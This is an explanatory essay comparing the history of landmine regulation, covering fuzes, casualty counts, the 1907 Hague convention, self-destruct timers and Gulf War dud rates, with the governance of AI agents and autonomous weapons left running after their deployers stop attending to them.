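# What landmine regulation teaches about governing long-deployed autonomous AI

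## What landmines are and why they are compared with autonomous AI

A landmine is a munition placed under, on or near the ground that explodes when a person or vehicle touches it or comes close. Armies laid tens of millions of them in the Second World War, and governments and armed groups still lay them. A mine needs no operator once it is in place, so it can kill years after the battle it was laid for. Governments have responded with special rules on mines, starting in 1980, and with a 1997 treaty that bans one class of them.

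Like mines, some artificial intelligence (AI) systems act after the person who started them has turned to other things, following instructions that nobody has looked at since. Governments have more than forty years of experience in regulating mines and far less in regulating AI of this kind. Whether that experience applies to AI is an open question, and answering it requires some knowledge of how mines work.

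### How a mine works and what armies use it for

A typical mine has a casing, a main charge and a fuze. The casing is made of metal, wood or plastic, and it holds the other parts and keeps out water. The main charge is the explosive, commonly TNT. The fuze is the trigger, which turns a physical change outside the mine into a small explosion that sets off the main charge. In a simple pressure mine, a footstep pushes down a plate, the plate releases a spring-loaded striker, the striker hits a very sensitive detonator, and the detonator fires the charge. This takes a fraction of a second, and nothing in the sequence depends on who is standing on the plate. Some mines do their damage through the blast itself, while others throw out metal fragments that can hit people some distance away.

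Anti-personnel landmines are small and cheap, but clearing them is slow and expensive by comparison. The online course chapter *Anti-personnel landmines* gives their usual size as 7 to 16 centimetres across and 5 to 10 centimetres high. It cites a 1994 US State Department publication for a price as low as three dollars for the simplest models.

Early mines did not last long. In 1573 the German military engineer Samuel Zimmermann devised one that fired by flintlock when somebody stepped on it or tripped a wire, but an untended flintlock soon fails, and black powder spoils in the damp. Percussion caps made the trigger dependable in the nineteenth century, and after the First World War TNT, which damp does not affect, became the standard charge. These engineering improvements gave mines the long life that later law tries to deal with, and a modern mine can stay active for decades.

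The main legal distinction is between anti-personnel and anti-vehicle mines. An anti-vehicle mine is set off by the weight of a car or tank, or by some other sign of a vehicle. The 1997 Mine Ban Treaty defines an anti-personnel mine as one "designed to be exploded by the presence, proximity or contact of a person". Amended Protocol II, a 1996 agreement on mines and booby-traps, has almost the same definition, but says "primarily designed". The word "primarily" lets a government argue that a mine a person can set off is really meant for something else, and the later treaty omits it.

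The distinction between anti-vehicle and anti-personnel mines is not perfectly clear. Some anti-vehicle mines carry an anti-handling device, a second trigger that fires if anyone tampers with the mine. Whoever sets it off will probably be on foot, but the Mine Ban Treaty does not count a mine as anti-personnel just because it has such a device.

Armies lay anti-personnel mines to stop enemy soldiers from lifting anti-vehicle mines, to form a barrier around a position, to keep an enemy off a piece of ground, or to slow attackers and steer them towards places where guns can reach them. At El Alamein in Egypt in 1942, the German defenders laid about half a million mines in two belts and covered them with artillery and small-arms fire. The Allies broke through but lost more than half their tanks, a fifth of those to mines.

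Most of these uses depend on the army that laid the mines staying nearby. A minefield delays attackers, which is most useful when defenders are there to shoot at them. Once the defenders leave, the minefield loses much of its military value, but the explosives remain. During the Cold War, armies learned to scatter mines from aircraft and artillery, which made this problem worse by quickly spreading large numbers of mines over large areas. *Anti-personnel landmines* attributes the heavy contamination of the 1980s to these delivery methods, low prices, and the spread of mines to non-state armed groups.

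### Who fires the weapon

A victim-activated weapon explodes when the person or vehicle it harms sets it off. A command-detonated weapon explodes when an operator decides at that moment to fire it, for example by sending a radio signal or a current down a wire. The two may use the same explosive, but only the command-detonated weapon has an operator who can see a child coming and hold fire.

With the American Claymore mine, the distinction depends on a small difference in hardware. The mine stands above the ground and throws steel balls in one direction. A soldier can fire it with a hand-held switch, or can attach a tripwire and walk away. It meets the definition of an anti-personnel mine only when the tripwire is used. Much of mine law classifies devices by how they go off, with little regard for what they look like or who made them. *Landmine Monitor 2025* (2025), from the International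 Campaign to Ban Landmines, a network of non-governmental organisations, likewise counts a home-made bomb as an anti-personnel mine if a person's presence, proximity or contact sets it off.

Amended Protocol II puts devices that an operator fires by hand or by remote control into a separate class of "other devices", along with those that go off after a set time. It also relaxes a precaution for victim-activated Claymore-type mines while the people responsible for them are still present. Soldiers may use these mines without the usual fence and markings for up to 72 hours if the mines are right beside the unit that placed them and military personnel watch the area to keep civilians out.

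### The casualties of 2025, and four agreements

The latest worldwide count, in the Campaign's *Landmine Monitor 2026*, published on 24 November, is at least 6,929 people killed or injured in 2025 by mines and explosive remnants of war (shells, bombs and other munitions that failed to explode or were abandoned). *2026 Landmine Monitor out now* (2026), a summary by the clearance charity Mines Advisory Group (MAG), puts the total 10 per cent above that for 2024 and describes it as the highest since 2020. *Mørkt år for minerydding* (2026), a Norwegian report from Teknisk Ukeblad, gives at least 1,955 dead and 4,930 injured. These add up to 44 fewer than the total, presumably because the researchers could not establish whether some victims had survived.

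In 2025, civilians were 84 per cent of the casualties whose status is known, and children were half of the civilians whose age is known. The civilian share was higher in 2024, at 90 per cent of 6,279 casualties, according to Human Rights Watch's *Landmines action needed to reinforce ban* (2025). But if each percentage held for the whole of its year's total, the number of civilians killed or hurt rose from about 5,650 in 2024 to about 5,800 in 2025.

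Myanmar and Syria account for half of the 2025 casualties. Myanmar had 1,891, and both the army and the militias fighting it are now laying mines. Syria had 1,602, a rise of more than 50 per cent, even though the main fighting was over. After the Assad government fell at the end of 2024, civilians went home in large numbers to areas where most of the explosives were already present. Yeshua Moser-Puangsuwan, a co-author of the count, told the Associated Press that these returns are driving the Syrian figure (ABC News, *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high*, 2026).

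Four international agreements come up repeatedly in what follows.

- The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW, 1980) is a framework to which governments attach protocols on particular weapons, and its members decide by consensus, so that one objecting state can block a decision.
- Amended Protocol II (1996) is the CCW's set of rules on mines; UNODA's *CCW Amended Protocol II*, a summary by the United Nations disarmament office, describes it as regulating mines without banning them.
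- The Mine Ban Treaty (1997), or Ottawa Convention, bans the use, production, stockpiling and transfer of all anti-personnel mines, and 162 states now belong to it.
- The Convention on Cluster Munitions (2008) bans weapons that scatter many small bomblets, some of which fail to explode and stay on the ground as duds, where they endanger people much as mines do.

Russia, China, India and the United States are among the countries outside the Mine Ban Treaty. The treaty bans only anti-personnel mines, whereas Amended Protocol II covers both anti-personnel and anti-vehicle mines.

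### The AI systems in question

An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. One example is the automatic gun that many warships carry to defend against missiles. Once the crew switches it to automatic, it fires when its radar detects an object whose speed and course match certain settings. Whether a landmine counts as a primitive autonomous weapon depends on how broadly "selects" is defined. A pressure plate distinguishes between things heavy enough to set off the mine and things that are not, but this is a very limited form of selection.

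An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions towards a goal over many steps, using tools and accounts. Suppose a traveller asks one to watch the price of a flight to Lisbon and buy a ticket when it drops below 100 euros. The agent checks the fare every few hours and, once it falls below the limit, fills in the airline's form and pays with the traveller's card.

An open-weight model is an AI model whose files anyone can download, copy and run. The "weights" are the numbers, set during training, that determine the model's behaviour. A student who saves such a model to a laptop can keep using it offline, even if the developer later takes the files down.

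A long-deployed AI system is one that can still act after its deployer has stopped attending to it. For example, a shop manager might set up an agent to reorder stock when it runs low, then leave for another job. If nobody tells the agent that the shop has switched from winter coats to garden furniture, it will keep ordering coats.

Whether a system is long-deployed depends on the people around it. The shop's software did not change when the manager left. An open-weight model stored on a disk does nothing until somebody runs it, so it is more like a mine in a warehouse than one in a field. Open-weight models matter here because an agent built on a downloaded copy can keep running where the developer cannot stop it.

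### The comparison

Mines and long-deployed AI systems both act after the people who put them in place have left, when a condition fixed in advance is met. Nobody checks at that moment whether acting still makes sense, even though the surroundings may have changed. Jody Williams, who coordinated the campaign for the ban, said that "once peace is declared the landmine does not recognize that peace". The flight agent could fail in the same way on a small scale, by buying a ticket when the fare drops in March for a holiday the traveller called off in February.

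These similarities are structural, and they do not prove that rules for landmines will suit AI. Some of the differences favour AI. A buried mine cannot receive a message, while most agents run on connected computers that somebody pays for, and the owner can switch them off if he or she remembers that they exist. The International Campaign to Ban Landmines calls mines inherently indiscriminate because nobody can lay one so that it will harm only a particular person. Software that analyses a camera image can at least try to tell a soldier from a farmer, though it may do so badly, and the traveller's agent could ask the traveller before it pays.

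In other ways, an AI agent is harder to predict and contain than a mine. A mine does one thing in one place, and an engineer can state beforehand what will set it off. An agent with access to email and a bank account can do many things, and its "preset condition" may be a loosely worded goal that the model interprets afresh each time. Software can also copy itself, which a mine cannot do.

A ban also gives up whatever benefits the banned technology provides. The campaign against anti-personnel mines argued that the suffering they caused far outweighed their limited military usefulness. A similar argument could be made against certain autonomous weapons, but it is much harder to make against a program that reorders stock, where the sensible remedy for neglect might be an expiry date or a named person in charge. The comparison therefore has to be tested one rule at a time. A limit on how long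 a device may stay active could suit an AI agent quite well, even if a duty to clear the ground, which was written for objects that stay where they were left, did not.

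## How a mine selects its victim, and what changes while it waits

A mine's fuze fires when some measured quantity passes a set level. An engineer chooses the quantity and the level during design, and nobody changes either once the mine is in the ground. Newer fuzes ignore some signals that would set off an older one, such as the tread of an animal, but even the most elaborate fuze cannot measure whether the person nearby is a soldier.

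### From pressure plates to seismic sensors

Mines in Ukraine use several generations of trigger. Human Rights Watch (2022) recorded pressure plates, tripwires and a seismic sensor among the mines found there. Most of the hand-laid mines it listed carried production marks from the 1970s and 1980s, so they were already decades old when soldiers laid them.

The simplest selection rule is a force threshold. A pressure plate rests on a support that gives way under a certain load. A footstep is enough to set off an anti-personnel mine such as the Russian PMN-4, but a person can often walk over an anti-vehicle mine without setting it off. Because the plate measures only load, one set for a footstep responds identically to a soldier, a farmer and a heavy enough goat. Changing the setting does not help much, because a stiffer plate spares small children and light animals but may also miss a soldier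 who treads carefully.

A tripwire extends the trigger beyond the mine. The wire runs from the fuze to a stake or a tree, and a strong enough pull draws out a pin and releases the striker. The fuze responds to tension on the wire, whether it comes from a boot, a deer or a falling branch. Tripwires are common on fragmentation mines, such as the Soviet OZM-72, which can hit people some way from the charge, including bystanders who never touched the wire.

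Magnetic fuzes need no contact. The earth's magnetic field is nearly constant at any one spot, but a large steel object distorts it, and the fuze fires when the distortion exceeds a set amount. This works well for detecting vehicles, though tractors and ambulances contain plenty of steel too. Except very close to an object, the distortion is roughly proportional to m/r³, where m is the object's magnetic strength and r is its distance from the sensor, so an object 20 centimetres away gives the same reading as one a thousand times stronger at 2 metres. If a fuze measures only the size of the distortion, a tool in somebody's hand can therefore set it off just as a passing vehicle would. The Economist reports this danger in Ukraine, where carrying metal during clearance by hand may be enough to set off a magnetic mine.

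The POM-3, a Russian anti-personnel mine that rockets scatter over an area, has the most selective trigger on the Human Rights Watch list. Its maker unveiled it in 2015 as the successor to the tripwire-fired POM-2, according to *Russian POM-3 anti-personnel landmines documented in Ukraine (2022)* (2022), a report by arms-identification specialists at ARES. When the mine lands, a seismic sensor embeds itself in the soil. The mine's electronics then compare ground vibrations with a stored catalogue of signatures.

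In Hromadske Radio's *russians use anti-personnel mines equip with seismic sensors* (2022), Ukraine's General Staff said the mine fires when it detects vibrations that resemble human footsteps and are strong enough to indicate that somebody is approaching. The warhead then jumps 1 to 1.5 metres into the air and explodes. Human Rights Watch's *Ukraine*, a report on Russian mine use, puts the lethal range of the fragments at about 16 metres, which is far enough to reach a whole family walking together.

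Comparing a signal with stored examples is a basic form of pattern recognition, and it removes some errors. The news report *New Russian land mine poses special risk in Ukraine* (2022) describes the sensor as effective at distinguishing humans from animals, so the goat would not set off the mine. The farmer is still at risk, because civilian footsteps resemble military ones. The strength condition is also imprecise, since a heavy person farther away and a light person close by can shake the sensor equally hard.

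This improvement most endangers the people who come to remove the mines. A deminer can avoid a pressure plate by finding it before stepping on it, but walking towards a POM-3 may be enough to set it off. Paul Heslop, who heads the United Nations Mine Action Service in Ukraine, says in Global Issues' *Deminers race to keep up with military technology* (2026) that the sensors in newer mines can detect a deminer arriving on foot or in a vehicle. The designer may have intended this, since armies use mines partly to stop enemy soldiers from clearing a path, but the same feature obstructs the clean-up after the war.

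### A fixed rule and a changing population

A mine's trigger cannot distinguish combatants from civilians, and how much this matters depends on who comes near it. As a hypothetical example, suppose that 1,000 people cross a minefield during a war and that 800 of them are combatants. Each person has a 2 per cent chance of setting off a mine, and the field holds so many mines that the explosions barely change the odds for those who follow. On average, 20 people will set off mines, of whom 16 are combatants and 4 are civilians.

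The war ends, and another 1,000 people cross, of whom only 5 are combatants. There are again 20 victims on average, but 19.9 are now civilians. Every mine has worked perfectly, yet the combatant share of victims has fallen from 80 per cent to 0.5 per cent.

Machine-learning researchers call this problem distribution shift, which happens when a system meets a different mix of cases in use from the one it was built or tested for. The example here is label shift, in which each type of case looks the same as before but the proportions change. Soldiers and farmers walk as they always did, but there are far fewer soldiers. An engineer who dug up one of these mines and tested it on a bench would get the same result in both periods, so only a study of who was crossing the field would reveal the fault.

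The correct response to the same person can change, as well as the proportions. A soldier whom the enemy could lawfully attack in June may no longer be a lawful target in July, after an armistice. In the example, the five combatants who cross in peacetime are no longer legitimate targets, so even 0.5 per cent overstates the share of casualties that serve a military purpose. Machine-learning researchers call this concept drift, meaning that the same input now calls for a different response.

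The return of civilians to Syria is a real case of a changed population, but it also increased the number of people walking on contaminated ground, which makes the two effects harder to separate. If peacetime crossings in the invented example grew from 1,000 to 3,000, the average number of victims would grow from 20 to 60 without anyone laying a new mine.

While a belt of mines waits, the army may also move the supply depot it guards, leaving it protecting nothing. The unit that laid the belt may disband, leaving nobody who remembers where the safe lane ran. Maps get lost, and many minefields may never have had an accurate one. Heslop's agency finds that artillery, rockets, helicopters and drones now lay most of the mines in Ukraine, and a crew firing from kilometres away cannot plot each mine as a soldier burying it by hand can.

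Mines can also move. Floods and landslides carry them out of marked areas and into fields that people believe to be safe. In *Mines*, the historian Dunley describes how naval mines from the Russo-Japanese War of 1904–5 broke loose from their moorings and drifted down the coast of neutral China. They had been laid where enemy warships would pass, but the current carried them to places full of fishing boats. At the Hague peace conference of 1907, the Chinese delegation said that the mines had killed between five and six hundred people.

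The explosive, by contrast, hardly changes. ReliefWeb's *Landmines* (2026), a factsheet on Ukraine, notes that these explosives do not expire and that munitions from the Second World War still cause incidents there. This makes mines more dangerous, because the reasons for laying one can disappear within weeks while its charge lasts for decades.

### How far better sensors would help

An obvious remedy for a mine that cannot distinguish a soldier from a farmer is a sensor that can. Suppose an improved mine fires on combatants as often as an ordinary mine does, but on civilians only a tenth as often. No existing mine is known to do this. The table shows the results for both mines in the invented populations.

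| Average victims per 1,000 people crossing (invented figures) | Combatants | Civilians | Combatant share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary mine, wartime | 16 | 4 | 80% |
| Ordinary mine, peacetime | 0.1 | 19.9 | 0.5% |
| Improved mine, wartime | 16 | 0.4 | 97.6% |
| Improved mine, peacetime | 0.1 | 2.0 | 4.8% |

Civilian victims fall by nine tenths in both periods, but a weapon that looks almost perfectly discriminating in wartime still harms about twenty civilians for every combatant once the war is over. An army that judged the mine by its wartime record would not foresee this. If a mine is k times as likely to fire on a combatant as on a civilian, and combatants are a share c of the people crossing, their share of the victims is kc/(kc + 1 − c). To keep that share at 80 per cent in peacetime, k would have to be 796.

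How high k could go depends on whether a sensor can detect the relevant facts. The POM-3 already uses vibrations to distinguish two-legged walkers from four-legged ones. A uniform doesn't affect the vibrations, but a camera could record it. Software might learn to recognise raised hands as a sign of surrender, but a soldier walking towards a seismic mine to surrender produces the same vibrations as one walking towards it to attack.

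In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) argues that no sensor will settle such questions in close ground combat. He describes a child crouching by a road, who might be playing, hiding, hurt or planting a bomb, and a figure at an upstairs window, who might be hanging out laundry or preparing to shoot. He says soldiers interpret these scenes from context and behaviour, whereas a computer only matches patterns. He concludes that AI may inform the decision to kill but should not make it.

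Ramos's own experience complicates the argument. In 2009, as a US Army Ranger platoon leader in Afghanistan, he authorised his men to fire after radio intercepts, his snipers and his machine-gun team had all supported the same conclusion. They hit the wrong location, and two Rangers were wounded. A trained human with good information had made a mistake that could have killed people, and Ramos accepts that an AI system that flagged contradictions might have changed the outcome. His claim that computers cannot supply judgment is also a prediction about a technology that is improving quickly. It would be unwise to base a law on the assumption that software will never interpret a street scene as well as a tired young soldier.

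However good the software becomes, some of the facts that decide whether an attack is justified cannot be observed at the scene. A camera in a field cannot record that two governments signed an armistice the previous evening, or that the depot behind the field is now empty. An ordinary mine cannot get this information from elsewhere because it has no receiver.

Ramos allows that autonomous weapons may work in places with little to confuse them, such as the open ocean. The drifting mines of 1904–5 suggest that those conditions may not last. The sea around a blockaded port may contain almost nothing but warships when a weapon is laid there, but a year later the weapon may have drifted elsewhere or other traffic may have returned.

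An AI agent left running faces a similar limit, although it usually has far more information. The agent that orders coats for a shop might read the shop's website, notice that garden furniture has replaced winter clothing, and stop. This is like giving a mine a better sensor. But if the owner has decided to close the shop next month and has told only the landlord, the agent cannot learn this from anything it can read. Unlike a mine, the agent could ask whether its instructions still stand, but this helps only if the message reaches somebody who knows the answer.

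### Automatic or autonomous?

People who write about autonomous weapons disagree over whether mines belong among them. Engineers often call a machine automatic if it gives a fixed response to a simple input, as a thermostat does, and autonomous if it works out its own response to a complicated situation. By that standard a pressure mine is automatic, because it does not search for targets and its designer can state in one sentence what will make it explode.

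Dunley calls early mines the most basic form of autonomous weapon because a mechanical device fired the charge and no human took part in the decision. He defines an autonomous weapon as one that can operate without human intervention once activated, and a mine clearly fits. The American definition, as quoted in Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, also requires the weapon to "select" its targets, which a mine does only if the word is read broadly.

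The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually known as Directive 3000.09, excludes mines, as did the original version, *DoDD 3000.09* (2012). The exclusion leaves open whether mines are autonomous or merely automatic, since the 2023 version also excludes some systems it calls autonomous, namely "autonomous or semi-autonomous cyberspace capabilities". The wording may since have changed. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, notes that a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered an update within 90 days.

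Because the 2023 directive excludes mines, it oddly places stricter requirements on a drone that searches for targets for an hour than on a mine that stays armed for thirty years. Covered weapons must complete their attacks within a period and an area that match the commander's intentions, or else break off or ask an operator. Officials must arrange monitoring for changes in the surroundings that call for new testing, and operators must have clear procedures for switching functions off. These rules address much of what goes wrong with an abandoned minefield, and an ordinary pressure mine could meet hardly any of them. The department may have thought separate rules on mines were sufficient.

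Sensor-fuzed mines make it hard to separate automatic weapons from autonomous ones. Just Security's commentary describes the Israeli Harpy, a drone that has been able to detect and attack radar transmitters since the early 1990s, as arguably autonomous under the Pentagon's definition. Like the Harpy, the POM-3 mine matches signals to a target type, though it uses ground vibrations instead of radio signals. The Harpy flies in search of its target while the POM-3 stays where it landed, which affects how large an area each threatens but is a strange reason to say that only the Harpy selects its target. The case for calling a plain pressure plate automatic is much stronger.

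In *Autonomous Weapons Systems*, remarks to a Red Cross and Red Crescent conference, Conroy (2024) points out that most modern weapons leave a gap in time and place between the decision to use them and its effect. For an artillery shell, the gap may last half a minute. Conroy thinks humans can remain in control despite this gap if commanders understand the weapon's autonomous functions and can vouch for how it will behave. Mines are an awkward case for this view because a soldier can understand a pressure mine completely and vouch for how it will behave without knowing who will step on it in twenty years.

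Conroy doubts that a focus on predictability will prevent the worst outcomes, since people may plan the harm and the machine may work exactly as they intended. Mines give another reason for doubt, because it is hard to predict whom a mine will harm even though its behaviour is highly predictable. A regulator worried about long waits should therefore focus less on whether the mechanism counts as intelligent than on whether a person will make or renew the decision near the time when the device acts.

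The label "autonomous" has legal consequences. Some governments want to ban autonomous weapons that target people, and a definition wide enough to include the POM-3 would cover a weapon that the Mine Ban Treaty already prohibits for its members. A definition that excludes everything automatic would give manufacturers a reason to describe their products as simple.

Calling a weapon immoral because it acts alone has not been enough to stop its use. Dunley recounts that Britain proposed a ban on naval mines at The Hague in 1907, but Germany and the United States resisted, and the conference produced only a weak agreement. Herbert Asquith, the British prime minister, called the mine "a hellish device", but by October 1914 he was ordering mines laid on an enormous scale.

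### Drones that deliver mines, and drones that wait

Recent monitoring has focused on mines laid by drones. MAG's *2026 Clearing the Mines report out now* (2026), which summarises an annual survey of clearance work, calls the use of armed drones to deliver anti-personnel mines a growing humanitarian concern. In and around Kherson, Ukraine, Russian forces have modified commercial quadcopters to scatter such mines, and Human Rights Watch reports that the mines have killed dozens of civilians and injured hundreds. Some mines are also now made close to the front, where soldiers can 3D-print a simple casing, fill it with explosive and have a drone drop it.

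In all these cases the drone only delivers the mine. A pilot chooses where the mine falls, and the fuze then applies the same fixed rule as if a soldier had laid it by hand. But drones change where mines are laid. In UN News' *Civilian dangers multiply as drones transform Ukraine’s battlefield* (2026), Heslop says the battlefield has become deeper and wider than it was when the two armies faced each other from trenches. Until the front moves, the people who encounter a mine between two trench lines will mostly be soldiers, but if a drone drops one on a road behind the front, a delivery van may drive over it the next morning.

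A drone can also wait on the ground for a target. Drone crews in Ukraine have landed armed drones beside roads, left the camera running, and taken off again when a target appeared. While a pilot decides when to attack, the weapon resembles a Claymore on a hand-held switch. If the designer replaces the pilot with a magnetic or seismic sensor that launches the attack, the drone becomes victim-activated. Software to guide such an attack may already exist. Russia deployed a drone called the V2U in February 2025 that Ukrainian intelligence described as autonomous, according to Just Security's commentary, and it can reportedly select and engage targets without an operator.

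A sensor-triggered drone would fall between two bodies of rules. If it lay on the ground and exploded when a person came near, it would closely resemble an anti-personnel mine, but if it took off and chased the person for a kilometre, its maker could argue that it was something else, even though nobody would have decided to attack in either case. The chase would also extend the danger beyond the landing spot, so fencing off that spot would no longer protect anyone.

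A designer could make the drone inert whenever it lost radio contact with its pilot, or could let its sensor trigger the weapon. Jamming is common in Ukraine, so an army has reason to prefer the sensor, and a drone that started under human control could then become a mine. The same choice arises with mines linked by radio. An operator could use the link to switch off an entire field when a ceasefire begins, but only if the mines can still receive the signal.

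A pressure mine with a spring-loaded striker can stay ready for decades without a battery, whereas a camera, radio or seismic sensor uses electricity for as long as it operates. A waiting drone with a flat battery can no longer detect or pursue anyone, but its explosive charge is still lying beside the road.

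## How well self-destruct timers work in mines, and what expiry means for AI agents

A flat battery ends a waiting drone's attack by accident, but engineers can also build in a time limit on purpose. They can make a mine that blows itself up after a set time, or one that needs electricity and carries only enough for a few months. Governments wrote a time limit for sea mines into a treaty as early as 1907.

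### The one-hour rule of 1907

The Hague peace conference of 1907 met two years after the Russo-Japanese War, whose drifting mines had killed hundreds of Chinese civilians. It produced a convention on sea mines, which the US State Department's Office of the Historian publishes in full. The convention covers automatic contact mines, which explode when a ship's hull touches them. Drifting mines had to become harmless within an hour after the person who laid them stopped controlling them, and moored mines as soon as they broke loose. Torpedoes had to become harmless once they had missed.

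The one-hour limit started when the crew lost control of the mine, whereas a modern mine's timer starts when the mine is armed. A crew that could keep control of its drifting mines could therefore keep them armed. A moored mine that stayed on its mooring had no fixed time limit. Governments promised only to "do their utmost" to make such mines harmless "within a limited time" and, if they stopped watching the danger zone, to announce it as soon as military needs allowed.

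The other rules had gaps too. Governments that did not yet own suitable mines promised to convert their stock "as soon as possible", with no deadline. The convention banned mining an enemy's coast with the "sole object" of stopping merchant ships, so a commander could avoid the ban by naming a second object. The convention applied only if every country fighting in a war had joined it, so a single non-member released all the others from its rules. On that wording, it has not strictly applied in any war since.

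The conference adopted so little partly because the American government, as Dunley recounts, valued a cheap and flexible weapon above the humanitarian case for Britain's proposed ban. According to The Spectator (1914), the German delegate opposed even a strict limit on floating mines, arguing that international regulations could not prescribe how to conduct a war. Colombia proposed a compromise that would have allowed countries to use mines only to protect their own coasts. The German and Austro-Hungarian delegates replied that attack and defence were hard to tell apart. The vote was 16 in favour and 15 against, with 6 abstentions and 7 delegations absent, according to Hansard (1914), the record of debates in the British Parliament. The proposal failed because 16 votes fell short of an absolute majority.

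Britain then voted for the weak text, although its delegate, Sir Ernest Satow, had attacked it. He said that letting countries at war lay mines anywhere in their area of operations gave them permission to "strew the high seas with mines", and that the loss of a neutral ship might cause a crisis that diplomacy could not resolve. His warning appears in the notes to *The Use of Submarine Mines* (1915), an American law journal article.

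When war began seven years later, the German ship Königin Luise laid mines in the open North Sea, according to Goldrick's 2018 naval history essay, *Anti-access for Sea Control*. The British sank her, but her mines sank the cruiser HMS Amphion the next day. On 23 August the British Admiralty complained that German mines on the trade routes "do not become harmless after a certain number of hours". This was a fair reading of the convention for drifting mines, but the convention set no time limit for moored ones.

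According to Hansard (1914) for 17 November, Britain laid no mines outside its own waters for the first two months, then mined the southern North Sea and published a warning. Its mines were no more reliable than Germany's. Some that it laid in the English Channel dragged their moorings several miles within days, and Goldrick notes that their designers had fully expected this. A wartime newspaper article, Papers Past's *Peril from Drifting Mines*, gives a Dutch count of 918 mines washed ashore in the Netherlands by early 1916: 484 British, 175 German, 58 French and 201 of unknown origin. The count is evidence of how often moorings failed, but not of how often the safety mechanism failed with them, because it does not separate live mines from harmless ones.

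The British navy did adopt a timer later in the war, because its minefields off the German coast also kept out British ships. Engineers fitted some mines with a plug that was meant to dissolve in seawater after 38 days and let the mine sink, so that ships could use the area or lay fresh mines there. The navy had good reason to want the plugs to work, but they proved unreliable. Goldrick reports fears that an old mine, still active after its time was up, had sunk at least one British minelayer.

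The 1907 convention remains the only treaty written specifically for naval mines, but lawyers have drawn a broader principle from it. As *Beyond Hague VIII* (Letts, 2014) states it, countries at war must keep some control over the mines they lay, or be able to make a mine safe if they lose that control. This principle covers more than deadlines, because a navy could satisfy it with a timer, a radio signal or a patrol boat.

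### How a modern scatterable mine ends its own life

Timers became more important once armies began to scatter mines from aircraft and artillery, because soldiers cannot easily find and remove these mines. *Military Operations* (2002), a report by the GAO, the US government's audit office, quotes the US Army's manual on how the Army's own mines work.

1. At launch the mine receives two arming signals. One is usually physical, such as the spin of an artillery shell, and the other is electronic. Needing both makes it less likely that a mine will arm in a warehouse.
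2. The electronic signal also starts the self-destruct clock. Before launch, soldiers set most systems to 4 hours, 48 hours or 15 days.
3. A short delay lets the mine come to rest and gives the aircraft or vehicle that dispensed it time to leave.
4. The mine then tests its own circuits. About 0.5 per cent of mines fail the test and blow up immediately.
5. A mine that passes stays active until something sets it off or its time runs out. It destroys itself somewhere between 80 and 100 per cent of the set time, so a 4-hour mine may go off at any point after 3 hours and 12 minutes.
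6. If the self-destruct mechanism fails, the battery runs down within 120 days, and the fuze, which needs electricity, can no longer fire. This is self-deactivation.

The early start in step 5 is a safety margin for soldiers who plan to cross the ground at the four-hour mark. Bomb disposal teams add another margin after the timer should have expired. If a Gator, an American mine dropped from aircraft, fails to destroy itself, they wait 22 days before going near it, about one and a half times its longest setting of 15 days. They then normally blow it up from a distance.

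Amended Protocol II turned this design into an international standard in 1996. Its technical annex, reprinted in the International Committee of the Red Cross's *Convention on Prohibitions or Restrictions on the Use of Certain Conventional Weapons* (2005), applies to all anti-personnel mines delivered from a distance and to hand-laid ones outside marked areas. No more than 10 per cent of activated mines may fail to self-destruct within 30 days. With the two mechanisms combined, no more than 1 in 1,000 activated mines may still function as a mine after 120 days.

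For 100,000 mines, this standard allows up to 10,000 to remain armed after a month and up to 100 after four months. It relies mostly on the battery running out, because if self-destruct only just meets its limit, self-deactivation must disable at least 99 per cent of the remaining mines. The protocol gave governments up to nine years to bring old stock into line, a long but fixed limit, unlike the "as soon as possible" of 1907.

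The annex requires mines to be "designed and constructed" to meet the limits, so a government has to show that the product complies, and nobody has to go back to a battlefield and count mines. The limits also cover only "activated" mines, so a mine that never armed is excluded from the 10 per cent even if it is lying in a field with its explosive inside.

The United States later set itself a stricter rule. The Department of Defense's *DoD Policy on Landmines* (2020) required every mine the country used, including anti-vehicle mines, to self-destruct within 30 days and to have a back-up that deactivated it. Some models were to last only two hours. The policy also required the armed forces to keep testing their stockpiled mines, particularly the timers.

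### The duds of the 1991 Gulf War

The United States made its largest combat use of these mines in the 1991 Gulf War. Its armed services reported using 117,634 mines, all of them self-destructing, of which 116,770 were Gators. The Department of Defense told GAO that self-destruct works 99.99 per cent of the time and self-deactivation more than 99.999 per cent. It based these figures on proving-ground tests of almost 67,000 mines over 14 years, which left no live mines.

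Kuwait hired companies to clear the battlefield, one for each of seven sectors. The American contractor Conventional Munitions Systems worked in a sector of about 3,100 square kilometres and reported 1,977 American mine duds there. The table compares that count with the number expected at each claimed failure rate.

| Basis | Failure rate | Duds from 117,634 mines |
|---|---|---|
| Department of Defense claim | 0.01% | about 12 expected |
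| Army manual, lower figure | 2% | about 2,350 expected |
| Army manual, upper figure | 5% | about 5,880 expected |
| Contractor's count, one sector of seven | at least 1.7% | 1,977 found |

The last rate is a minimum because it assumes that every American mine of the war fell in that one sector. Pilots dropped many of them elsewhere, including on suspected missile transporters. Multiplying the count by seven would also be wrong, since nobody knows how evenly the mines fell.

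The Department of Defense called the contractor's data unreliable. Its best evidence was that the contractor had counted 746 duds from an artillery-fired anti-tank mine, when American forces had fired only 432 of them. It also said that the contractor had misidentified ordnance and confused the names of mine systems, and it objected that GAO was mixing mines with other unexploded munitions. GAO replied that the department had offered no figures of its own and had used the same contractor's data in a study of clean-up costs. The department's programme manager for mines had visited the site, thought the work thorough and seen unexploded American ordnance there. Kuwait also paid the contractor by the area cleared, which gave it no reason to inflate its count.

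The 746 anti-tank duds are a real problem for the count, but even without them the dud rate is well above the claimed 0.01 per cent. Excluding all the artillery-fired mines leaves 1,046 Gator duds, or 0.9 per cent of all the Gators used, again assuming that all the Gators used fell in that sector. At the claimed rate, there would have been about 12 duds.

Unrecorded mine use cannot explain 1,977 duds at a failure rate of 1 in 10,000, because that many duds would take nearly 20 million mines. The United States owned about 19 million mines of all kinds in 1990 and took 2.2 million to the Gulf. Some officials suggested that American forces might have used many thousands more mines than they recorded, and the records were poor. One army report described more than 35 Gator missions that the air force had flown without reporting or recording them.

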